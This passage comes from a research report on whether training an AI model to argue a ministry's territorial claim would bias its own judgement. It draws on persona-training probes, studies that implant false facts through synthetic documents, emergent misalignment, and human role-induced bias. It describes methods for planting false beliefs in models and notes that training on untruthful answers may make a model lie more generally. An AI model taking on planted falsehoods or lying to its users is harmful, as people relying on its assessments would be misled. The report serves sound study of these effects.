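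How well this works depends on the layer and the model. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models.

### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to test whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they prepared 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's first list includes the claim that light travels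 through a substance called the aether. The second list let them check whether any change was specific to the character's beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B these characters in several ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the person. Persona fine-tuning added an adapter trained on 300 answers in the character's voice. A deeper method, Open Character Training, started with a written account of the character's outlook. The researchers then trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and afterward trained it on the character's self-reflections. For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment in the same model by training it on bad medical advice.

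They measured the effect in three ways. For the probe, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, then compared scores before and after training. A shift of +0.25 would move a statement a quarter of the way from typical falsehood to typical truth. For the challenge test, they inserted the false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by the claim. For the reasoning test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim and counted how often the model answered as if the claim were true.

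| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona fine-tuning result is the best evidence that a model can play a role without adopting the character's false beliefs. The model stayed in character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about who it was, yet it usually gave up the character's false beliefs after one mild challenge, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it was not giving in to every challenge. The probe results also partly matched the challenge results for individual statements. The model defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation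 below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

More in-character training had little effect on this behaviour. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, it defended her false beliefs only 3.3% of the time. A model trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice defended its false claims 45.8% of the time. The probe shift for Lovelace rose from −0.03 after 4,000 examples to +0.17 after 7,049, which might be an early sign of internal change. But in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the shift fell from +0.07 to −0.05, so the rise may be noise.

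The results of Open Character Training are much harder to reconcile with the idea that a model's view of what is true stays stable. After this training, the same model playing the same characters defended most of their false beliefs and usually reasoned from them. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. An advocate trained this deeply might both assert the ministry's claim and deny that a foreign ship landed on the island in 1887.

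The probe shifts in the table are not strictly comparable. The +0.05 is a before-and-after difference. Sturgeon and colleagues also describe the +0.124 as a gap between falsehoods the character would believe and those it would reject, measured at an earlier layer. The +0.28 covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. On ordinary facts, the misaligned model's shift was about +0.01, yet it still defended false claims about them at a high rate. Some of its 56% defence rate therefore reflects general stubbornness. The defence and reasoning rates are a safer basis than the probe shifts for comparing the two kinds of character training.

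### What a probe may track instead of belief

A probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones may track something other than truth, because true statements also tend to be more familiar, more probable as text and closer to what a helpful assistant would say. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may partly measure coherence or likelihood. They ruled out one alternative by fitting a second probe to separate what a character such as Darwin would believe from what he would reject. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply detecting the character's beliefs.

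*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that a probe may rely on features specific to one task, and that a model might also store truth in a form that a linear formula misses. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* points out that even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it writes an answer. There is some evidence that it does. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers pushed a model's activations along a truth direction and its answers became more truthful.

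A more serious problem is that the representation can change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to Google's Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The scores for other science questions flipped, so the probe classified wrong answers as factual. It had apparently tracked the answer the situation called for rather than the correct one.

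Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe with opposite-day examples included to prevent this error. They then gave the model prewritten conversations, including one about whether it was conscious. Scores for basic science stayed roughly the same, but scores on the subject of the conversation flipped again. When two models in the script argued for and against machine consciousness, the scores swung back and forth. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

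If the ministry's model behaved the same way, testing it on chemistry and capital cities would reveal no problem even if its representation of the island dispute had reversed. These experiments changed only the text of the conversation, not the model's weights, so the effect would not carry over to a new conversation. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that a model keeps one fixed representation of the truth whatever role it plays.

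### No single believer

If what a model represents as true depends on the role it is playing, there may be no fact about what it believes outside those roles. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defend this position in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that when a text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model plays that character. They write that "it is role-play all the way down" and deny that there is a true self underneath with its own opinions.

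The model starts a conversation with a range of characters it might be playing, and the conversation gradually narrows that range. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object. The model answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

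This account still distinguishes between kinds of false answer by whether and how they vary. If the model is making something up, its answer will vary when the user asks again. If its weights contain wrong information, it will repeat the error. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers will depend on the audience. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only a car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer lies to each about what that customer doesn't know, and anyone who plays both customers in turn can catch the lie.

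The ministry could test its advocate similarly, by asking about the 1887 landing as a foreign journalist, as an allied diplomat and as one of the ministry's own lawyers. If the model tells only the journalist that no ship landed, the falsehood is confined to its role as press officer. If it tells all three, the advocacy has probably affected the persona that the lawyers rely on.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and they say it is unclear how far their account holds after fine-tuning, which the ministry plans to use. Marks and colleagues apply a similar idea to finished assistants, but they don't promise that what a model learns while playing a role will stay confined to that role. They compare training a model to bringing up a child. A child who is praised for bullying becomes a bully, while a child who is praised for playing a bully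 in the school play becomes a better actor. The outcome depends on whether the training makes clear that the model is acting.

The effect also depends on whether the advocacy involves lying. Marks and colleagues discuss an assistant told to keep its system prompt secret. It could tell a user that it doesn't know the prompt, or that it can't reveal it. Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the untruthful one will make the assistant more willing to lie in general. On that reasoning, an advocate that learns to decline questions about the weak points of the island claim is safer than one that learns to deny them. This prediction comes from the theory, and they report no experiment that tests it.

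### Training a model to pretend

One experiment, however, tested whether what a model learns in training can stay confined to a role. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The 24 facts ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, to the absurd, such as a new law of gravity.

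The models adopted most of the false facts. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F could use the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. For most facts, the models kept giving the false version through four rounds of argument with a second model. Telling them to ignore their recent training and reason from first principles made only a small difference.

Slocum and colleagues then tried to prevent this by starting every document with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue. The notices weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but they absorbed the contents anyway. Adding notices to training conversations instead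 of documents also helped only with the absurd facts.

The apparent quality of the source made no clear difference either. Documents that cited famous institutions implanted facts about as well as those that cited invented institutions or none. So a ministry that labels its speeches as partisan before training a model on them should not expect the label to keep the model from absorbing their slant.

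An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues wrote training conversations with a system prompt that listed the false facts, labeled them as false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role play without changing its ordinary, truthful persona. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief in the facts, but only the conversation format kept the model from believing any of them.

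This is the most encouraging result for the ministry, because the experiment resembles a plan to train the advocate under an explicit role and then remove the role. But the prompt in the experiment stated that the material was false. An order to write the strongest case for the island claim doesn't indicate whether the claim is sound, and most of what a careful brief contains is true. The ministry wants its model to learn about the real treaties in the brief without adopting the writer's view of how much they prove. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn one without the other.

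### From the aether to the island

The historical characters are also a limited guide to a live dispute. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the models from persona fine-tuning and Open Character Training with the character's system prompt still in place. For persona fine-tuning, this makes the result more impressive, because the model gave up Darwin's errors even while it was supposed to be Darwin. For Open Character Training, we don't know how much of the 62.3% would remain if the model answered as an ordinary assistant. The ministry's lawyers need that figure because they would be questioning the model outside its role. Wu and colleagues found that much of a trained shift survived a change of system prompt, which suggests that the figure could be substantial.

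The training also differed in content. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned all fifteen personas on the same 300 questions, including "Who are you?" and one about a smell that brings back memories. A model that answers these questions in the role of Darwin gets little practice arguing for the aether. The ministry's model would argue for the same claim in thousands of training examples, and the lawyers would then ask it about that claim.

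Darwin's errors are also unusually easy for a model to resist, because its training data includes many explanations of why the aether does not exist. There is no similar consensus about how a court will rule. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts took hold more firmly when the original model rated them as more probable, and this prior probability explained about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. An 80% chance of winning a case is almost as plausible as a 60% chance. The ministry's model could therefore reject all of Darwin's mistakes and still come to overestimate the island claim.

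The depth of the training may matter most. A ministry that finds its lightly trained advocate unconvincing will be tempted to train it more heavily, and Open Character Training shows that heavier training can change what a model defends and, to some extent, what it represents as true. That method trained the model on reflections in which the character sincerely described himself or herself. A hired advocate's reflections could instead describe taking cases on both sides and telling clients the truth. Training on those might teach the model to keep advocacy separate from honest assessment, but nobody has tried it.

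### Where the two views part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that training a model for a role sometimes changes its behavior outside that role and sometimes doesn't. They disagree about which will happen when a model is trained as a national advocate, and their disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can address.

It is unclear whether findings about people carry over to models. If people who argue an assigned side come to overrate it, a model that learned from human writing might do the same. But people may overrate their side because they want to feel honest or to win, and a model might imitate their arguments without having those motives.

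Another question is whether any bias lies in the conversation or in the model's weights. Lampinen and colleagues changed a model's representations using only text, and a bias of that kind disappears when the lawyers open a new conversation. A bias in the weights would be present from the start of every conversation, including those where nobody has mentioned advocacy.

Sturgeon and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both trained their models on examples, so their results may not carry over to models rewarded for changing people's minds. Such a reward doesn't specify which character the model should play. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona engages them best. If sincere patriots persuade readers better than hired advocates do, a reward for persuasion could favour the patriot. The reward could also improve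 the model's grasp of the weak points in the ministry's case, since a good advocate has to know which objections to avoid.

The last is whether a model can keep what it argues in a role separate from its own assessments when both concern the same subject. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, the model did this when every training conversation stated that the facts were false and told it to pretend. The ministry needs its model to do this when its lawyers ask about the same island, treaties and court that appear in the briefs, and only the person asking has changed.

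## Whether people who argue a case come to believe it

Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how arguing an assigned case affects people's opinions. The results matter to the ministry because its model learned to write partly from text by human advocates, and because some of the processes that change an advocate's mind may also occur in training. A finding about people applies to the model only if the process behind it also occurs in the model, so the most useful experiments are those that separate one process from another.

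### Writing against one's own opinion

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith had male Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said his usual assistant was away and offered some students $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant, actually a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group skipped this step. An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in then asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

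The control group's average rating was −0.45 and the $20 group's was −0.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The $1 group's average was +1.35. Calling the tasks fun changed the students' opinions only when the payment was small.

Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* predicts this pattern. A student who found the tasks dull but called them fun has two conflicting thoughts, which is unpleasant, but less so if he had a good reason to lie. The strength of the dissonance depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the combined weight of the thoughts that clash with the statement and *C* is that of the thoughts that support it. As an invented example, suppose that *D* is 4, and that *C* is 1 for a student paid $1 and 12 for a student paid $20. The ratio is 0.8 for the first student and 0.25 for the second. The first has more discomfort to remove, and he can remove it by deciding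 that the tasks were fairly enjoyable.

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that discomfort isn't needed to explain the result. According to his *self-perception* theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who sees a student praise the tasks for $20 assumes he did it for the money. If the student is paid only $1, the onlooker assumes he means it, and the student draws the same conclusion about himself.

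Janis and King suggested an older explanation, that people convince themselves by thinking up new arguments. Psychologists call this *self-persuasion*, and it requires neither discomfort nor self-observation. Festinger and Carlsmith describe Janis and King's experiments, in which people who improvised a speech for a view they opposed moved further towards that view than people who only heard a speech or read out a prepared one.

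The 1959 result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 of the original 71 students, which left only 20 in each group. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. Of those seven, two had told the hired student the truth, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. These three had probably not persuaded themselves of anything, and leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average.

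Later researchers usually asked for an essay instead of a lie, and varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they earned. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their university's tuition fees, which most of them strongly opposed. The experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse and told another to begin. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies the university should look into. Most students had given their opinion of the fee rise at least a week before the experiment.

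| What the students wrote | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the rise beforehand (1–9) | Change in support | How conflicted they felt (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, with a choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Arguments for higher fees, without a choice | 4.44 | 1.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Arguments about other policies, with a choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

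Writing an essay in favour of higher fees made students more supportive of them, and whether they could refuse made no detectable difference. Among students who could refuse, those who argued for higher fees ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about something else. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Support also rose by 0.47 points in the group that wrote about something else, so about half of the change in the other two groups had a cause other than the essay. The ministry needs a control model for the same reason.

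The result is hard to explain with dissonance theory. The students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted, but among those who had a choice, the most conflicted ended up less favourable to the rise than the others. This isn't conclusive, because students who had persuaded themselves may have remembered feeling less conflict. The result is also hard to explain with self-perception theory, because students who were ordered to write should have had at least as good an outside explanation for their essays as people paid $20 had for lying. Self-persuasion fits best, because students who think of good arguments for higher fees can be persuaded by them whether or not they chose to write the essay.

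Critics replied that the students without a choice had still felt fairly free, near the middle of the scale. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that nine earlier studies reported evidence for dissonance even though their low-choice groups had felt freer than these students. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per group. The 1983 experiment they based the replication on had ten people per group and reported an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

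A government official who writes a brief under orders should therefore not assume that being ordered to write it keeps his judgement from changing. But the effect was small, and even after writing, the average student was firmly against the rise, at about 2.6 on the nine-point scale. The students were also asked what the university ought to do, whereas the ministry's lawyers want to know what a court will do.

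### Describing someone to suit a listener

Advocates also choose their words to suit an audience, which can change what they later remember. In 1978, Higgins and Rholes asked students to read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be described favourably or unfavourably. For example, a man who has few friends and feels no need to rely on anyone could be called independent or aloof. Each student then described the man, without naming him, to a listener who supposedly knew him and had to guess who he was. The experimenters told the student beforehand whether the listener liked or disliked him.

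Students read an essay about a man and then wrote a description of him, which was kinder if their listener liked him. When they later tried to recall the essay accurately, their memories had the same slant as their descriptions, even if they were first asked after two weeks. Psychologists call this the *saying-is-believing* effect. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) recount in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* that the effect disappeared when students expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it.

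Writing a slanted description was not enough to bias memory either. In one experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues, some students slanted their descriptions and then learned that the listener had failed to identify the man. Their memories showed no bias. In another, students slanted their descriptions for a listener from a different social group, and their memories again showed no bias. The difference in memory bias depended on how far students trusted the listener's judgement of people.

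Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) explain these results by a wish for *shared reality*. When the facts are ambiguous, people feel surer of a view if someone they trust holds it too, and they can get this assurance by agreeing with a listener. A person who adopts the listener's tone for another purpose, such as winning favour, doesn't get this assurance and has no reason to change his own view.

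*Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) cites a 2008 study in which students who adapted their description of a person to earn a reward or to be polite did not show the usual bias of later remembering the person as they had described them. In the paper's first experiment, with 156 students, the bias depended on whether students adapted the description of their own accord or only because they were instructed to. In the second, the researchers gave students false feedback about how well they judged other people. Only those whose feedback left them needing reassurance slanted their descriptions of a man and later remembered him accordingly.

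This suggests that someone who praises the island claim because it is his job should remember the evidence accurately. However, Echterhoff and colleagues also describe a 2002 study by Todorov that explicitly told some participants to tailor what they said to the audience. The instruction removed the bias from their overall impression of the man but not from their memory of the facts. An official affected in the same way might believe he was being impartial while relying on a biased memory of the facts.

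The effect also moves speakers towards what their listeners already think, which an advocate might not expect. A press officer who softens the island claim for sceptical foreign journalists may later remember it as weaker than it is, while one who writes for patriotic readers at home may remember it as stronger. A foreign audience only partly protects against this bias. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2017), the bias returned when German speakers addressed three Turkish listeners who shared an opinion of the man, which gave the opinion more authority. Pinelli (2022) notes that if listeners have enough authority, the bias can occur even when the speaker writes nothing.

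### Advocates who draw their side by lot

Most hired advocates start with no strong opinion of their case, but people assigned a side tend to judge it stronger than others do. This is called *role-induced bias*. Practising lawyers show it when they predict the results of their own cases, but they may have taken those cases because they already believed in them. Researchers rule out this explanation by assigning the sides themselves.

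*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) studied 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a mock US Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case, with one student representing the government (the petitioner), one representing the accused traders (the respondents), and one acting as judge. In most of the classes, students received their role and about 1,200 words of material no more than half an hour before the ten-minute argument. Students were then asked in an anonymous survey which side would win.

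About 50% of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with about 20% of the traders' advocates and 40% of the judges. The two groups of advocates differed by 30 percentage points, give or take 11. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the real case, so nobody knows which prediction was right. But the students had read the same material and had not chosen their sides, so if the two groups disagreed on average, at least one was biased.

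This is the human experiment closest to what the ministry's lawyers want from their model, because the students were surveyed after they argued and were asked for a frank prediction. The average can also hide how the bias is spread, since the gap is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased and the rest simply backing their own side.

Preparing for longer made no clear difference. In the one class in Spamann's study that received its roles five days ahead, the gap was 29 points. An earlier study by Eigen and Listokin found a similar bias among students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a practice case. The bias may appear in the first hour and grow little afterwards, although the 29-point estimate has a margin of error of 26 points.

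To test a simple remedy, Spamann showed half of the students in the last two classes a message before the survey. It reminded them that they had been advocates and asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among those who saw the message and 31 among other students who had received their roles in class. The experiment gives no reason to rely on such a reminder, but only 51 advocates saw it, too few to rule out a large effect.

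People can become biased before they argue anything. *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 participants, which found that an incentive to advocate was enough to change beliefs about a person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. In one experiment, a fictional finance director named Harrison was on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. The instructions stated whether he was guilty, then assigned each participant to prosecute or defend him and offered $10 to the five best performers on each side. The "trial" required no arguments. Defenders had to press the space bar quickly whenever the word "guilty" appeared under his photograph, and prosecutors did the same for "innocent".

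Another experiment compared people who expected to prosecute Harrison with people who learned the same rules but knew they would never play. In a third, the researchers warned participants that their role might bias them and that they had to judge Harrison accurately to win. Across the series, Melnikoff and Strohminger found the bias even when people could earn money for true beliefs, and even among professional lawyers, who are trained to keep advocacy and judgement apart.

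Experience of arguing both sides does not remove the bias either. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. The debaters' factual beliefs, and their confidence in their position, moved towards the side they were assigned. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour-long exchange of arguments with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

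### Why listing weaknesses worked

A more demanding remedy did remove the bias. Spamann describes experiments from the 1990s by Babcock, Loewenstein and others, in which students were randomly assigned a side in a dispute about facts and tried to negotiate a settlement. After half an hour of preparation, they overrated their own case and often failed to agree. In 1997, Babcock and colleagues asked participants to write down the weaknesses of their case before negotiating, which removed both the bias and the extra failures to agree. In a 2018 study, Schweizer also removed the bias caused by an assigned role by asking people for a separate probability for each part of a calculation, then showing them the total their answers implied.

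Self-persuasion can explain why a list of weaknesses might work better than a reminder. For example, an official might judge the island claim by what share of the arguments he can recall support it.

| Stage | Arguments for | Arguments against | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing briefs | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After a month of writing briefs | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| After a reminder to be neutral | 12 | 4 | 75% |
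| After listing the weaknesses | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Writing briefs made the official think of six more arguments for the claim and none against it. The reminder changed his intentions but gave him no new arguments to weigh. Only the list of weaknesses made him think of more arguments against the claim. He could also have corrected his estimate by remembering that he had looked only for arguments in favor. But Spamann's students apparently adjusted too little for this, even though their legal training had taught them to weigh both sides.

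This cannot be the whole explanation, because Melnikoff and Strohminger's participants became biased without having to produce any arguments, though some may have started looking for them as soon as they knew their side. In other research that Spamann cites, the bias persisted after people had given up their role and no longer had a reason to want their side to win. This suggests that the role had changed how they understood the evidence, which is the kind of change the ministry should fear in its model.

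### Which processes could occur in a model

The discomfort of arguing against one's own view gives little reason to expect that advocacy training will shift a model's assessments. Nobody has shown that training produces a state in a model that changing its answers would relieve, and in the large replication, discomfort did not explain why even people's views changed. Researchers have since run a version of the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only within single conversations.

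The wish for shared reality is also hard to find in fine-tuning, because a fixed set of briefs has no listener. But its absence doesn't make the model safer, because in people this wish also filters what they come to believe. Students didn't adopt the listener's view when they didn't trust the listener's judgement. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained lacked a reliable filter of this kind, since warning notices did little to stop them from absorbing plausible falsehoods. A model may therefore absorb every claim in its training text that seems likely enough, even where a press officer writing for an audience he distrusts might privately discount it.

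Bem's self-perception theory, in which people treat their own statements as evidence of what they believe, has a closer parallel in AI training. In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about the character that the model plays. Wu and colleagues' results fit this parallel, since sentences had the most effect when the model learned them as its own replies. In both accounts, a statement should have less effect when there is a good outside reason for it, such as a $20 payment for a student's lie or a user's request for insecure code.

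The evidence from people and from models conflicts on whether an open assignment to argue a case prevents this change. Students who wrote under orders changed their opinions as much as students who could refuse. Betley and colleagues' model did not become broadly misaligned when the user had openly asked for the insecure code. The model experiment deserves more weight here because it is about models. But Betley and colleagues measured whether the model became malicious, and while a request can make insecure code look innocent, it doesn't make an argument less convincing. If the ministry's model drifts because the briefs contain good arguments for the claim, an open assignment in every training example might not prevent it.

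The one-sided search for arguments is the human process most likely to affect the model, because it requires no feelings, only a collection of arguments that leaves out one side, as the ministry's briefs do. The model read opposing arguments in its original training, but training on the briefs would make it more likely to produce the supporting ones when it reasons about the island.

How the ministry trains the model could affect how strong this effect is. If the ministry fine-tunes the model on finished briefs, staff have already found the arguments, and the model is like Janis and King's participants who read out a prepared speech. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the arguments itself, which is more like improvising. The participants who improvised changed their minds more, so reinforcement learning might produce more drift. The comparison is loose, though, because a person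 can forget a speech after reading it out, while every training example changes the model's weights.

It is harder to find an equivalent in AI training for having a side to win. Melnikoff and Strohminger's participants knew about the bonus before they started, whereas in reinforcement learning the model is scored only after each reply and may never be told about the score. A system prompt that orders the model to defend the claim is closer to the human situation, but its direct effect ends when the ministry removes the order.

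The ministry's lawyers could easily try Babcock and colleagues' remedy on a model by asking it to list the weaknesses of the island claim before asking for an estimate. This should help if the training has only made supporting arguments come up more often, but much less if it has changed what the model represents as true, because the model might then leave out the 1887 landing or explain it away. The lawyers could check for omissions by comparing the list with one from the original model.

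### How far the human results can guide a forecast

The human experiments suggest that any error in a model's assessments would probably favour the side it was trained to argue. When people argue for a side, their opinion of it usually rises. This happened with students, lawyers and experienced debaters, on both moral and factual questions. The main exception is when speakers adjust what they say to suit a sceptical audience, which could shift their opinion the other way.

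The size of the effect in a model is hard to estimate from these studies. Five minutes of essay writing moved students by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and less than an hour in a role produced a gap of 30 points. The ministry's model would learn from thousands of examples, and the change would remain in its weights until someone removed it. No experiment on people involves anything similar. Most of these studies also measured opinions within minutes of the task, so they provide little evidence of how long the bias lasts.

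Psychologists had to compare people assigned to different sides, because the same person cannot be both an advocate and someone who has never argued the case. The ministry can compare its model with a copy from before the advocacy training, so it does not need to rely on estimates from studies of law students.

Human advocates can also affect the model through its original training data. In the invented example with three personas, the hired advocate's private estimate was 60%, the same as the neutral assistant's. Spamann's results suggest that real advocates are less detached. If we add half of the 30-point gap between the two sides, a more realistic hired advocate might say 75%. This is only a rough illustration, because the students' figures are shares of people who predicted a win, not probabilities.

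With that change and the same weights, the model's estimate after training on the briefs would be 82% instead of 79%. Adding candid internal assessments to the training would lower it to 72%, instead of 65% in the original example. Even a model that had fully adopted the persona of a hired advocate would be 15 points too optimistic. If the ministry wants its model to learn from advocates who can judge their own cases, it should choose internal assessments by people whose past predictions were well calibrated.

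## Whether writing for one side shifts a model's judgement within a conversation

A model that has just written an essay for one side tends to judge that side more favourably for the rest of the conversation. The ministry could run into this problem even if it never trains a model for advocacy. If an official asks an ordinary chatbot for a brief on the island and then asks, in the same conversation, how the court would really rule, the answer depends partly on the brief.

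### Essays for and against Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with a version of the essay experiment that psychologists run on students. In their first study, they told the model that they were collecting essays of about 600 words on the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and that it was free to present him as a good or a bad leader. They also said that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed the other, which was praise in 50 conversations and criticism in another 50. In 50 control conversations, they asked for an essay about the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve of statistics.

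They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should answer from its "true perceptions" of Putin, not from the essay. They asked it to rate his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision from 1 to 7. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another.

The model's ratings of Putin shifted even though it had been told to set the essay aside. Lehr and colleagues report the shifts as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Compared with the control group, the model rated Putin 2.16 higher on this measure after praising him and 1.80 lower after criticising him. The gap between the two essay groups was 3.78. The comparable figure for students who argued for higher tuition fees was 0.26.

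That comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than a room full of students, which makes *d* larger for the same shift. According to Harvard's news article on the study, *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after writing a favourable essay than after writing a hostile one, and his effect on Russia two points higher. If each essay caused half of that 1.5-point gap, it moved the model's rating by about an eighth of the scale. The students moved by about a fifteenth of theirs, so the model's shift was roughly twice as large, not eight times.

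It was still a fault in the model's judgement. The model wrote the essays from what it already knew, so they contained no new evidence, yet it gave the same man two different ratings. At most one of them can have been its best assessment. Nobody can say which was more accurate, because there is no correct score for a president's vision. According to the article, the result also held for essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

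### Telling the model that it can choose

Lehr and colleagues ran a second study of 900 conversations. In half of them, they offered the model the same choice as before. In the other half, they told it which kind of essay to write, using the words "I insist". The table shows the average rating of Putin, where 0 is the average for the whole study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Essay | Rating when ordered to write | Rating when told it could choose |
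|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one (Cohen's *d* of 3.23 and 4.18). The effect of choice hardly changed after controlling for the quality and favourability of all 600 Putin essays, as scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.5, so better essays did not explain it.

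Dissonance theory ties the effect of choice to a person's sense of self, so Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious. In *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, Lehr told Dolan (2025) that he had expected the essay's tone to carry over into the ratings but had not expected choice to matter.

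### The objection that any text would do

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that a model can produce these results without having a self. A language model calculates each new word from all the text in its *context window*, which holds the conversation so far. If that text praises Putin, whoever wrote it, later text will tend to praise him too.

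They tested this by repeating the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message already containing it in others. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every version, even when the model had not written it. A person who reads someone else's essay has done nothing that needs justifying, so dissonance cannot explain the shift in those conversations.

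However, these repetitions did not compare giving the model a choice with giving it an order. On that point, Cummins and colleagues argue only that small changes in wording often have large and odd effects on models, and that nobody has shown this change to be different. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had described mimicry, not sentience, and offer new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence. Even if a model reacts more strongly to its own essays than to a user's, that would not establish a sense of self, because the model could have learned from human writing that people usually agree with what they have written.

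The choice result rules out the simplest explanation, that only the essay's tone matters. But the two requests differed in more than choice, since one was polite and the other insistent. The polite wording raised the ratings slightly even after an essay on the normal distribution, where the model had no side to choose.

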